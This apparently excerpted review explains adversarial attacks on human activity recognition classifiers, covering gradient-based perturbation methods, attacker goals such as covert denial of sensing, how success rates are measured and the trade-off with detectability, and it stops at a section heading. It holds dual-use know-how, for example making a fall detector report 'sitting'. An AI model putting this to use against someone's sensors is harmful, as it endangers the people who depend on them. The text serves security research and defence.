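# Misclassification attacks on human activity recognition: attacker goals, attack strength and detectability

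## How activity recognition works and how small input changes mislead it

Human activity recognition (HAR) identifies what a person is doing, such as walking, sitting, climbing stairs or falling, from a short stretch of sensor data. The data may come from a smartwatch, a Wi-Fi receiver, a small radar or a camera that tracks the body's joints. Fitness trackers rely on HAR, and researchers and companies also build it into elderly-care monitors, rehabilitation programmes, games and smart homes. A machine-learning model, now usually a neural network, classifies the activity. A small, carefully computed change to the input can change such a model's answer, even where a much larger random disturbance would not.

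A small change to the input is called a perturbation, written δ, and an attempt to exploit one is a misclassification attack. Some attackers want output from which no one can tell what the person is doing. Others want any wrong label, and others want a specific wrong label.

### From sensor to label

In *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022) attacked a system that recognizes a person's activity from devices worn on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. All three devices measure acceleration along three axes. The wrist and ankle devices also measure rotation and magnetic field, and the chest device also records an electrocardiogram. The devices take readings fifty times a second, and a server classifies the activity as one of twelve, from standing still to jumping back and forth.

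Raw readings contain noise, so a typical system filters them first. It then cuts the continuous stream into windows, short stretches of equal length that it classifies one at a time. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, note that most systems cut the stream by sliding a frame along it, because this is simple and works in real time. In the three-device system, a window lasts ten seconds and has 500 readings per channel. Leaving out the electrocardiogram, there are 21 channels (nine of acceleration, six of rotation and six of magnetic field), so one window contains 10,500 numbers.

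Older classifiers work from features that software computes from the window, such as the average and spread of each channel. Systems based on radio signals often compute a spectrogram instead, which shows how much energy the signal has at each frequency over time. A neural network can skip this step and learn its own features from the raw window. Kurniawan and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the readings in time order and carries a running internal state from one to the next.

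The network's last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each activity ($z_1$ to $z_{12}$ here), and the label is the activity with the largest logit. Many systems also convert the logits into probabilities that add up to one, which doesn't change their order. If walking scores highest with 6 and climbing stairs is second with 4, the system reports only walking, so the user doesn't see which activity came second or how close its score was.

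### Four kinds of input

Accelerometers measure how a body part speeds up, and gyroscopes measure how fast it turns. The readings depend heavily on where the device is worn. In tests by Kurniawan and colleagues, a model using only the chest device could not tell standing from sitting, while one using only the ankle device recognised 88% of the standing windows. With all three devices, the model could recognise every class.

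**Wi-Fi channel state information (CSI)** is a by-product of ordinary communication. Every packet contains pilot symbols, a pattern that the receiver already knows. The receiver compares the signal that arrives with this pattern to estimate how the room weakened and delayed each frequency. Each estimate is a complex number, with one per frequency and packet. A common 20 MHz channel has 52 such frequencies (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*). A person's movements change the reflections, and therefore these numbers, in patterns that a neural network can learn to classify, so the person doesn't need to wear a sensor.

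**Radar** measures motion more directly. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the type that most current sensing research uses, which sends out chirps of steadily rising frequency. The echo returns after a delay, so its frequency is lower than that of the outgoing signal by $2dS/c$, where $d$ is the distance, $S$ the rate at which the frequency rises and $c$ the speed of light. Changes in the echo from one chirp to the next give velocity through the Doppler effect. Plotted over time, the velocities form a Doppler spectrogram in which the torso and the swinging limbs leave different traces.

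**Skeletons** are lists of joint coordinates for each frame, which software extracts from depth-camera footage or ordinary video. A skeleton is a far smaller input than the video it comes from. Unlike with CSI, a person can play it back as a stick figure and judge whether it moves like a human.

### The Wi-Fi sensing standard

Early Wi-Fi sensing relied on chips that were not designed for it. The first widely used tool needed modified drivers and processed its data offline (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025, *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*). IEEE, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, has since added official support for sensing in the amendment IEEE 802.11bf, published on September 26, 2025, five years after it approved the project. The amendment is in force and covers sensing in the licence-exempt bands between 1 and 7.125 GHz and above 45 GHz (IEEE, 2025).

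The amendment standardises how devices obtain sensing measurements. It does not supply a classifier or guarantee any accuracy, so a manufacturer who wants to detect falls still has to train a model, and the product will have that model's weaknesses. Products can also work without the standard. The Next Web's *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors* describes an opt-in service that the American internet provider began rolling out in its current form in August 2026. The service raises an alert when something moves, which is much cruder than labelling the activity. *Revoluce v chytré domácnosti*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, lists it among the services that already work without 802.11bf, and warns that a Wi-Fi 6 or Wi-Fi 7 label does not mean a router supports the standard. According to The Next Web, chipmakers including Qualcomm and MediaTek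 are building support into newer chips.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes expect access points and small household devices to capture and process CSI themselves, with dozens of sensing nodes in a large building. For an attacker, this mostly means more places to interfere.

### Why a small change can flip a label

Suppose a window $x$ has the correct label $y$, and the closest rival is label $k$. Write the gap between their logits as $m(x) = z_y(x) - z_k(x)$. As long as $m$ is positive, $y$ beats $k$. Now add a perturbation δ. For small changes,

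$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i .$$

Each term in the sum is one input number's slope (how strongly it affects the gap) times the attacker's change to that number. If the attacker can change each number by at most ε, the best choice is to change each by exactly ε in the direction that shrinks the gap. No term then cancels another, and $k$ overtakes $y$ once ε times the sum of the absolute slopes exceeds $m(x)$.

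For example, suppose every slope for the 10,500 numbers in the wearable window has a size of 0.05, and ε is 0.01. The attacker can lower the gap by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,500 = 5.25, which is enough to erase a comfortable lead of 5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the gap by only about 0.05, roughly a hundredth as much, so a classifier's resistance to noise is a poor guide to its safety. Sah and Ghasemzadeh report that carefully computed changes cause far more errors in real models than random noise does, even when the noise is much larger.

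An attacker who controls only the ankle device can alter only 4,500 of those numbers, and would need an ε of about 0.022 to close the same gap. The formula is only approximate because a neural network's slopes vary with the input, so a perturbation of the calculated size may fall short or overshoot.

### Three ways to compute the change

An attacker can either set a limit on the size of the perturbation, $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, and look for an error within it, or look for the smallest $\delta$ that causes an error. Both approaches need a measure of size, and a perturbation can be small by one measure and large by another. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single input value, the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, and $L_0$ counts how many values changed.

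The **fast gradient sign method** (FGSM) is the argument above turned into a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label, and the step changes every input number in the direction that increases $J$. To get a chosen label instead, the attacker computes the loss with that label in place of the correct one and subtracts the step.

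**Projected gradient descent** (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind and recomputes the slopes after each one, which avoids much of the approximation error. If a step leaves the budget, PGD moves the result back to the nearest point inside it. The basic iterative method, which Sah and Ghasemzadeh used on wearables, is nearly the same, except that PGD usually adds a random starting point.

The **Carlini–Wagner method** searches for a small perturbation rather than filling up a fixed budget. For a chosen label $t$, a common version minimises

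$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(0,\ \max_{k\neq t} z_k(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta)\Big),$$

where the second term disappears as soon as $t$ has the largest logit and the constant $c$ sets how much that matters compared with size. It tends to find smaller perturbations than FGSM, but it has to solve a new optimisation problem for each input, which takes time. Kurniawan and colleagues got around the delay by training a second network to produce perturbations on demand.

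### What the attacker knows and can reach

All of these methods need slopes, and calculating slopes directly requires a copy of the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has this copy and knows every other detail of the system. Li and colleagues argue that such access is often realistic for Wi-Fi sensing, because many systems build on pre-trained models that anyone can download.

In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge. If the system answers queries, the attacker can estimate the slopes from how its scores respond to test inputs or, with more effort, trace the boundary between two activities from the labels alone. The remaining option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, computes the perturbation on it, and hopes the real system makes the same mistake. This is less reliable for wearables than for photographs. The substitute may have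 been trained on data from different people or from a sensor on a different part of the body, and Sah and Ghasemzadeh found that transfer weakens sharply as the two datasets become less similar.

The attacks described so far change the input to a finished model. An attacker with earlier access can instead corrupt the training data, so the model learns the errors. *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (2022) defines *label flipping* as changing the activity labels attached to sensor readings during data collection, while leaving the readings unchanged.

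In many studies, the researcher adds δ to a stored window of data and runs the classifier again. Li and colleagues object that a real attacker can rarely do this, since the receiver is often someone else's phone or watch. Altering the radio signal on its way to the receiver is more feasible but less precise. The altered signal still has to cross the room, reflect off furniture and pass through the receiver's filtering, so the δ that reaches the network is not exactly the one the attacker computed. The attacker also doesn't know in advance what the person will be doing, and so needs a universal perturbation, one fixed change that works on most inputs. A success rate measured on stored data is therefore better evidence about the classifier than about the danger to people in their homes.

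### Who would attack, and why

Researchers worry most about attacks by an outsider on a victim. Li and colleagues imagine an elderly-care system that reports a fall as watching television, so that no alarm goes off. They also describe a smart entrance that recognises residents by their effect on the Wi-Fi signal and opens for an intruder. The entrance classifies identity rather than activity, but the attack is the same. Kurniawan and colleagues add that someone who can degrade a health service at will could extort its users. The researchers offer all three as hypothetical scenarios to motivate their work.

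In insurance, the wearer is the one who cheats. Some health insurers give discounts to customers whose trackers show regular exercise, and some websites pay people for being active or let them bet on reaching their goals. In *Breaking Fitness Records without Moving*, Fereidooni, Classen and colleagues (2017) got Fitbit's servers to accept activity records they had made up, and told the company before they published. They forged the classifier's output rather than fooling the classifier. A dishonest customer will take whichever route is easier, so although this case is good evidence that customers have a motive to cheat, it is weak evidence that they would do so by perturbing the classifier's input.

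Finally, some people may not want a machine to sense them. Radio passes through walls, and Han and colleagues point out that a thief could use a home's Wi-Fi signals to find out whether anyone is in. Companies also hold such data, and Comcast's terms, as The Next Web quotes them, allow it to disclose what its motion service generates to third parties without further notice. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats privacy protection as a separate branch of the field, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe people adding controlled noise to the signal to mask their movements. A tenant who does this to a neighbour's sensor is mathematically the same as any other attacker, with an objective and a budget, but whether she is in the wrong depends on who installed the sensor and whether anyone asked for her consent.

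## Three attacker goals: denial of sensing, any error, a chosen error

A tenant who wants to hide from a neighbour's motion sensor only needs to make its output useless. Someone who wants a fall to go unnoticed needs the detector to report anything except a fall. A customer cheating a health insurer that gives discounts for exercise needs a specific label, such as "running".

The classifier gives window $x$ the label $C(x)$, and $y$ is the person's true activity. An untargeted attack succeeds on a window when $C(x+\delta) \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds when $C(x+\delta) = t$, where $t$ is a wrong label that the attacker picked in advance. Denial of sensing succeeds when no one can infer from the output what the person is doing, which can only be judged by comparing labels over many windows. Denial is complete when each label comes up equally often whatever the person is doing, so that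 "sitting" is as frequent while she walks as while she sits or falls.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), an early study of attacks on neural networks, has a longer list of goals, including merely lowering the classifier's confidence, which has no effect on a system that reports only the top label. It also distinguishes between altering a specific input so that the network assigns it to a target class and creating any input, even a meaningless one, that the network assigns to that class. In activity recognition, the attacker usually starts with a real person's activity, so a targeted attack has both a true label and a chosen one. An attacker may also have a goal between causing any error and causing one chosen error, such as getting any label from a set of harmless ones.

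Other authors use "targeted" differently. *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* applies it to poisoning that changes the model's behaviour on particular instances, whatever label results. Han and colleagues describe targeted attacks as forcing the model to misclassify specific activities, which specifies the activity to be misclassified but not the label it should receive. Under the definitions above, an attack that causes every fall to be given some other label but leaves walking unaffected is selective but untargeted.

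### Availability or integrity

Security engineers classify attacks by the property they break, such as availability (the system works when someone needs it) or integrity (its output is correct). In *SoK*, a review of physical attacks on sensors, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply both properties to measurements. An attacker can break availability by overwhelming a measurement with intense noise, for example by jamming an ultrasonic sensor with ultrasound, or break integrity by producing a false measurement that looks legitimate. Under this scheme, denial of sensing is an attack on availability, while untargeted and targeted attacks are both attacks on integrity.

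The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), instead classifies all evasion (changing the input to a finished model) as an attack on integrity. For models that classify or predict, it lists only poisoning and attacks on a model's energy use or response time as availability attacks. In a presentation, Vassilev describes an availability breakdown as disrupting timely and reliable access to the model. On a strict reading, a perturbation that makes activity labels meaningless would therefore breach only integrity, since the model still produces output on time.

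A fall detector that answers promptly but at random is unavailable to anyone who needs to know about a fall, so defining availability as whether a sensor responds seems too narrow. It makes more sense to classify an attack by what the attacker wants to take away, which means that evasion can be an attack on either availability or integrity.

"Denial of sensing" is a loose term, and many papers equate it with an untargeted attack. Li and colleagues write that their untargeted attack aims to disable the sensing system, but they define it by the wrong labels it causes. Han and colleagues write that untargeted attacks "aim to degrade the overall system performance". Gopalakrishnan and Hailes use untargeted attacks on activity recognition to simulate attacks on availability. *Cross-layer Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2025), a paper on networks that both communicate and sense, lists malformed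 messages and oversized sensing requests under denial of service, neither of which involves fooling a classifier.

### Always wrong is not the same as useless

If an attack makes a fall detector with two labels, "fall" and "no fall", wrong every time, its untargeted success rate is 100%, and a carer who trusts the labels will do the wrong thing. But once she notices the pattern, she can recover the truth by reversing each label, so the attack misleads her for a while without hiding whether a fall occurred.

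With more labels, the leak depends on how the errors are distributed among them. The table assumes six equally common activities and an observer who knows how the attack behaves and tries to work out the true activity from the label.

| Output of the attacked classifier | Windows still labelled correctly | Windows the observer gets right |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed wrong label for each activity, with no label used twice | 0% | 100% |
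| One of the five wrong labels, at random | 0% | 20% |
| One of the six labels, at random | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Always "sitting" | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Random output over six labels is right one time in six, so the observer could do as well by guessing. A perfect denial attack on this system would therefore score only 83.3% as an untargeted attack. An attacker who pushed accuracy below one in six would give the observer information, because the observer could then rule labels out.

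A perfect targeted attack with "sitting" as the chosen label also produces the stuck classifier in the bottom row. A universal perturbation that forces the same label on every input achieves both a chosen error and denial of sensing, so a high targeted success rate can be better evidence of denial than a high untargeted success rate.

Chance-level accuracy doesn't prove denial either. A classifier that always labels walking correctly and swaps the other five labels in a fixed way is also right one time in six, yet the informed observer can recover every true label. When events are rare, high accuracy doesn't rule out denial. If one window in 10,000 contains a fall, a detector that always outputs "no fall" is 99.99% accurate but provides no information. To demonstrate denial, a researcher should publish the confusion matrix, which gives the share of each activity's windows that received each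 label, and check whether its rows are alike.

In practice, untargeted attacks probably leak a fair amount of information about the true activity. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022) found that they easily converge on a few classes, and that the wrong label usually belongs to a class bordering the true one. If walking is mostly misclassified as running and hardly ever as sitting, the wrong label still narrows down what the person was doing.

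### Lost data and useless labels

Denial can be overt or covert. In overt denial, the data stop arriving or are visibly ruined, and the system can raise a fault alarm. Li and colleagues note that several earlier attacks disturbed the Wi-Fi channel enough to lose packets, which users could notice. In covert denial, windows of sensor data keep arriving and the system outputs plausible labels at the usual rate, but the labels are unrelated to what the person is doing.

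Wi-Fi allows covert denial because sensing can fail while communication continues. Geng and colleagues point out that an attack on the sensing channel need not occupy the wireless channel or slow traffic. Their example is IRShield, which uses a software-controlled reflecting surface to interfere with sensing but not communication. A household could keep streaming films with no sign that its fall detector had stopped working.

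Covert denial is more dangerous for people who depend on the sensor, because a carer who sees "sitting" instead of an error message has no reason to check on the patient. The tenant hiding from her neighbour may not care whether the denial is covert. Covert denial is also harder to achieve than the table suggests. If labels were drawn at random every ten seconds, the output would show someone falling, climbing stairs and sitting down again within half a minute. The label for each window would be plausible on its own, but an hour of them would be absurd. A detector that always reported "no fall" would attract much less attention.

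### Turning two of the goals into optimisation problems

An attacker after an error looks for the smallest change that produces it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the targeted problem as

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t .$$

For the untargeted problem, the condition becomes $C(x+\delta) \neq y$. The altered input must also be valid. For example, image pixels have to stay between 0 and 1, and Li and colleagues keep their altered Wi-Fi amplitudes positive and within a reasonable range.

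Methods that follow slopes can't use these conditions directly, because a label jumps from one activity to another with no slope in between. The attacker therefore replaces the condition with a margin loss, which measures how far the attack still has to go. Let $Z_i$ be the logit of activity $i$ for the altered window. The untargeted loss is

$$L_{\text{any}} = \max\Big(Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i,\ -\xi\Big),$$

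and the targeted loss is

$$L_t = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\ -\xi\Big).$$

In both cases the attacker minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,L$, which for a chosen label and $\xi = 0$ is the Carlini–Wagner objective given earlier. The untargeted loss is positive while the correct label leads, zero at a tie and negative once any other label has overtaken it. The targeted loss stays positive until $t$ has overtaken every other label, including wrong ones that the attacker doesn't want. (Li and colleagues print a minus sign in front of the untargeted loss. Taken literally, that would reward the optimiser for strengthening the correct label, so the plus sign is the form to use.)

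The constant $\xi \ge 0$ sets how far the wrong label must lead. Once the lead reaches $\xi$, increasing it does not reduce the misclassification loss any further, so the optimiser only works on shrinking $\delta$. With $\xi = 0$, a bare lead is enough, but it may not survive transmission across a room. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a library of attacks and defences, instead adds the constant (called κ there) to the score gap and cuts the result off at zero. This makes the targeted loss larger by exactly κ, so the same perturbation minimises both versions.

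In Carlini and Wagner's test on images of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded when the weight $c$ was below 0.1. With $c$ above 1, it always succeeded but changed the images more than necessary. They recommend searching for the smallest $c$ that works.

They also explain why the loss uses logits instead of probabilities. When a classifier is very confident, small changes to the input barely move its probabilities, but near the boundary the probabilities shift abruptly. A $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore much too large by the end. Logits change more evenly, so one value of $c$ works throughout the search. The best of the seven losses they compared gave results about three times as good as the worst. A researcher who picks a poor loss will find only large perturbations and may wrongly conclude that the classifier is hard to fool.

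Neither margin loss captures denial of sensing, because each scores one window at a time. An attacker who wanted only denial would have to compare the outputs across activities and penalise any difference between them. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes simulated attacks on availability using an ordinary untargeted objective, which rewards errors whether or not they still reveal the true activity.

### A recogniser with three activities

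A toy example shows how much more a chosen error can cost. The input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the scores are

$$\text{walk} = x_1, \qquad \text{sit} = -x_1, \qquad \text{fall} = 2x_2 - 0.2 .$$

At the input (1, 0) the scores are 1 for walking, −1 for sitting and −0.2 for falling, so the label is "walk".

For an attacker who wants any error, "fall" is the easiest target. The smallest change that makes walking and falling tie lowers $x_1$ by 0.24 and raises $x_2$ by 0.48, which brings both scores to 0.76. This change has length $\sqrt{0.24^2 + 0.48^2} \approx 0.537$, and going any further in the same direction flips the label. An attacker who wants "sit" has to lower $x_1$ to 0, a change of 1.0. Energy is proportional to the square of the length, so the chosen error takes about 3.5 times the energy. A budget of 0.6 is enough for the first attacker but not for the second.

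The untargeted loss starts at a score gap of 1.2 and the targeted loss at 2, a ratio of about 1.7, while the distances differ by a factor of almost 1.9. The ratios differ because the distance to a boundary is the score gap divided by how fast the gap can close, which is $\sqrt{5}$ per unit of change for "fall" and 2 for "sit". In a different classifier, the class with the second-highest score might not be the nearest error. Requiring a more decisive error, with $\xi = 0.4$, raises the two distances to 0.72 and 1.2.

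Forcing a chosen error takes at least as large a change to the input as causing any error. Any perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel a window as "sit" also causes an error, so the smallest change that causes any error cannot be larger than the smallest one that produces "sit". Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, and often less accurate, way of running a targeted attack on every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original input. The argument assumes that both attacks use the same window and the same measure of size, and that both find the exact minimum. Real optimisers only approximate the minimum, so published results can show a smaller change for the chosen error without contradicting the argument.

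The extra change needed for a chosen error depends on the pair of activities. An attacker who wants the walking window labelled "fall" needs no extra change, since that is the nearest error anyway. For a fall at the input (0, 1), where falling scores 1.8 and the other two labels score 0, walking and sitting are both 0.805 away. Disguising this fall as sitting therefore takes no more change than causing any other error, which is a concern for the elderly-care case. Among the ten handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner needed an average $L_2$ change of 1.94 to reach the easiest wrong label, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest, so the easiest label took about a third of the change needed for the hardest.

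In their radio tests, Li and colleagues saw slightly lower success for some pairs of similar activities, such as squatting and sitting, and attribute this to the similarity between the signals. Distance to the decision boundary would suggest the opposite, that similar activities are the easiest to confuse. The lower success may come from using one shared perturbation for all activities, which can't take the shortest path across the boundary for each, but their results don't show whether this is the cause.

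### Success rates that mislead

Researchers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are stronger. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021), a study of defences for image classifiers, calls them much stronger because they lowered accuracy far more in its tests. Much of the disagreement is about what "stronger" means. A targeted attack achieves more when it works, but within a fixed budget it should work less often. The size of the difference in *Target Training*'s results is harder to believe. All its targeted attacks on digits cut accuracy by less than 3%, while Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack succeeded on every digit they tried.

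In the tests where Li and colleagues altered stored data, the targeted attack had a higher success rate than the untargeted one, at almost 100% compared with 89.83%. Part of this gap comes from how they define the two rates. The untargeted rate is the classifier's clean accuracy minus the share of attacked windows that it still labels correctly. Clean accuracy was 96.57%, so the untargeted rate could not exceed that even if every attacked window were misclassified. The targeted rate is the share of attacked windows that receive the chosen label, so it can reach 100%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their definition can make the untargeted rate lower than the targeted one.

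The classifier still labelled 6.4% of the windows correctly on average under the untargeted attack. If any wrong label counts as a success, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of windows, and the gap between the two attacks narrows from roughly ten percentage points to about six.

A plausible reason for the rest is that the two rates cover different windows. Before any attack, the targeted rate was 0.58%, about what a 3% error rate gives when spread over five wrong labels. It would have been near one in six if the count had included windows where the person was already doing the target activity. The targeted rate therefore apparently excludes those windows, while the untargeted rate includes them. If a universal perturbation pushes every window towards "sit", people who really are sitting still get the correct label, so an untargeted attack has to push their windows towards some other label. The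 rule that a chosen error can't be easier to cause than any error holds for a single window, so it doesn't cover this comparison.

The choice of inputs matters in other studies too. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of image classifiers, excludes inputs that the model misclassified before the attack. Otherwise, the attack's success rate would include errors the model already made. As Carlini and Wagner observe, if a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attacker can succeed on the other 20% of inputs without changing them.

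An average success rate can also hide large differences between activities. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) attacked a recogniser with six activities and counted only windows that the recogniser had classified correctly before the attack. Untargeted success averaged 80% across the six activities, but it was 100% for two, between 84% and 89% for three, and only 20.97% for the last. If the system were meant to detect falls, its vulnerability would depend heavily on whether falling was the resistant activity or one of the two at 100%. The same study changed the classification of a window from "standing" to "walking", and the model's confidence was above 99.99% both before and after the attack, so high confidence was no protection.

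A low success rate may only mean that the attack was poor. In the image comparison, the single-step method FGSM reached its chosen label less than 3% of the time, and a larger budget made it worse. A version with ten small steps did very well on the same models. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends trying several attacks and counting an input as vulnerable if any of them works. If one attack fools the classifier on 60 windows out of 100, another on 70, and at least one of the two works on 85, the classifier is vulnerable on 85.

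Comparisons between tasks need the same care. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used untargeted attacks on activity recognition and targeted attacks on the identification of people. They found activity recognition far more vulnerable and concluded that vulnerability depends on the task, but they had changed the attacker's goal as well as the task. Their scoring partly answers this objection. For each sample they tried up to five wrong identities and pooled the successes, and one of their datasets contains only five people, so the attack there covered every wrong answer. If a hit on any of them counted, the attack was effectively untargeted, and a harder goal can't explain the low success rate on that dataset.

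None of these rates reflects whether the attack is detected. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), another image study, proposes counting only the successes that get past a detector, by multiplying the success rate by the share of attacks the detector misses. If an attack works on 90% of windows and the detector misses 30% of attacks, the score is 27%. This is exact only if the 30% is the miss rate for successful attacks, because the detector may miss weak, unsuccessful attacks more often.

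## What counts as being noticed, and why stronger attacks are easier to detect

Multiplying an attack's success rate by a detector's miss rate assumes that the detector is the only observer. A carer might still hear footsteps upstairs while the screen reports "sitting", and a neighbour might notice that the Wi-Fi keeps dropping. Calling an attack stealthy therefore means little unless the claim specifies the observer and what that observer measures.

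### Who might notice

| Observer | What the observer measures | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher with the clean and altered data | The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) | A small change with an odd shape |
| A person looking at the data | Whether a plot or stick figure looks real | Fine detail, and any data that nobody plots |
| A network user | Lost packets, stalled video, dropped calls | Any change that leaves the connection working |
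| A traffic monitor | Packet rates, formats, timing and senders | Valid packets that arrive on time but distort the sensing |
| A statistical detector | A score computed from the window or from the classifier's inner layers | Changes that leave the score alone |
| A carer or relative | Whether the reported activities make sense in sequence | A wrong label that fits the rest of the day |

Calculating the PSR requires both the original and the altered version of a window, which in practice only the attacker or a researcher has. A low PSR therefore does not guarantee that the attack would go unnoticed in the home.

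*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a range of standards for what counts as "unnoticed" by people looking at the data. Under the strictest, a person can't tell the altered input from the particular original it came from. A looser standard allows obvious changes as long as the content survives. For example, a pirate streaming a boxing match might crop the picture to get past a copyright filter. Viewers can see the cropping, but they want the pirate to succeed. A still looser standard accepts any input that looks genuine. Under the loosest, nobody checks the input, and the attacker can submit whatever works.

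A carer who reviews a recording after a suspected fall sees only the altered version, which must look genuine but need not match the original. Much the same applies when an insurance customer doctors her own tracker data, because the attacker is the person closest to the sensor. Many papers limit a norm of δ, the change made to the signal, which Gilmer and colleagues describe as a proxy for human perception. This proxy is especially rough for Wi-Fi channel state information (CSI), because few people know what a normal CSI plot looks like.

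A network user notices an attack through its side effects. A traffic monitor, a program that inspects packets for signs of intrusion, may flag an unfamiliar sender or a burst of packets at odd intervals. Neither normally checks how a person's movements affect the radio channel, so covert denial of sensing could go undetected by both.

Someone who follows the reported activities sees only the labels, not the signal. She will notice even a perturbation at −60 dB if it produces an absurd sequence of labels, but she might miss one a thousand times larger, as big as the signal, if the sequence is plausible.

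### Units of size

The PSR compares the Euclidean length of the perturbation with that of the clean window:

$$\text{PSR} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2}, \qquad \text{PSR in dB} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

A norm ratio of 0.05 is −26 dB. Radio papers often invert the ratio and state a signal-to-noise budget, counting the perturbation as noise. The same perturbation then has a budget of 26 dB, and a larger number means a weaker attack.

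| Signal-to-noise budget | Largest norm ratio | Perturbation energy as a share of signal energy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 26 dB | 0.05 | 0.25% |
| 20 dB | 0.1 | 1% |
| 10 dB | 0.32 | 10% |
| 5 dB | 0.56 | 32% |

The range is wider than it looks in decibels. An attack with a 5 dB budget can use more than 3,000 times the energy of one with a 40 dB budget.

The PSR also doesn't show how the attacker distributes the change across the signal. Suppose the 10,500 numbers in the wearable window all have a size of about 1. At a PSR of 0.05, the attacker can change every number by 0.05, or change only one number by 5.1. Both attacks have the same PSR, but the single large change would stand out on any plot.

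The PSR also depends on whether the signal includes gravity. An accelerometer at rest still registers 1 g from gravity, so a change of 0.05 g is 5% of its reading. If the wearer is sitting nearly still and her movements contribute only 0.01 g, the same change is five times the size of the movement, or +14 dB. A study that subtracts gravity before calculating the PSR will therefore report a much larger figure for the same attack than one that doesn't.

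### Damage minus a penalty for standing out

An attacker who wants to avoid detection usually has to give up some damage. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, put both aims into one objective:

$$\max_{x_c}\ W(x_c) - \phi\,\Lambda(x_c).$$

Here $x_c$ is a data point that the attacker adds to the training data. $W$ is the damage, measured by the loss of the resulting model, and $\Lambda$ is how much the point looks like an outlier. The weight $\phi$ sets how much the attacker cares about not standing out. When $\phi$ is zero, the attacker considers only damage, while a very large $\phi$ produces a point that blends in and does little harm.

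Frederickson and colleagues tested the idea on LASSO, a form of linear regression that selects useful features by setting the weights of the others to zero. When they reproduced an earlier attack on LASSO that maximised only $W$, the attack point moved to the edge of the region the attacker allowed. That edge is often arbitrary. Income in a credit dataset, for example, has no natural maximum, unlike the brightness of a pixel.

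Such points are easy to find. For each of three public datasets (spam emails, credit applications and votes in the US Congress), the researchers mixed two attack points with 40 genuine examples and ran four standard outlier detectors. Three of the four detectors gave the attack points the highest scores on every dataset.

In the improved attack, $\Lambda$ was zero while the point stayed within a chosen distance of its nearest genuine neighbour, and infinite beyond that. This hard limit replaces the gradual penalty, so the attacker adjusts the distance instead of $\phi$. A smoother penalty tended to leave the search stuck at poor solutions, and the researchers left it out of their experiments. With the distance set to 1, the attack points hardly ever had the highest outlier score, and most scored far lower.

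In a test on artificial data, one attack point among 50 genuine ones cut the model's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8% when the defender had no filter. When the defender discarded any point too far from its nearest neighbour, the attack could lower accuracy only to about 94%, so the filter prevented roughly three quarters of the damage. The attack point had to stay within the filter's distance to have any effect, which limited the harm it could do.

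Frederickson and colleagues favour a strict filter in this case, but their results provide little support for one. Accuracy was 94.1%, 94.2% and 93.9% at cut-off distances of 1, 3 and 5 respectively. They also acknowledge that a strict filter discards legitimate data when conditions drift. In activity recognition, it could discard data showing the new gait of someone recovering from a knee operation.

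On the three real datasets, outlier scores from all four detectors generally rose as the attacker let the poisoned point stray further, so the trade-off is fairly well supported for poisoned regression. But none of the data came from activity sensors, and someone poisoning a regression can place a new example almost anywhere, whereas someone attacking a trained recogniser has to alter a window of real movement.

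Frederickson and colleagues see no reason why other stable models should behave differently. They also argue that a more robust model makes attacks easier to detect, because the attacker needs a bigger change to do the same damage. They base this second claim on a comparison with earlier image studies and a conceptual diagram. It is a plausible extension of their results, but they have not tested it.

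### Detecting changes that people can't see

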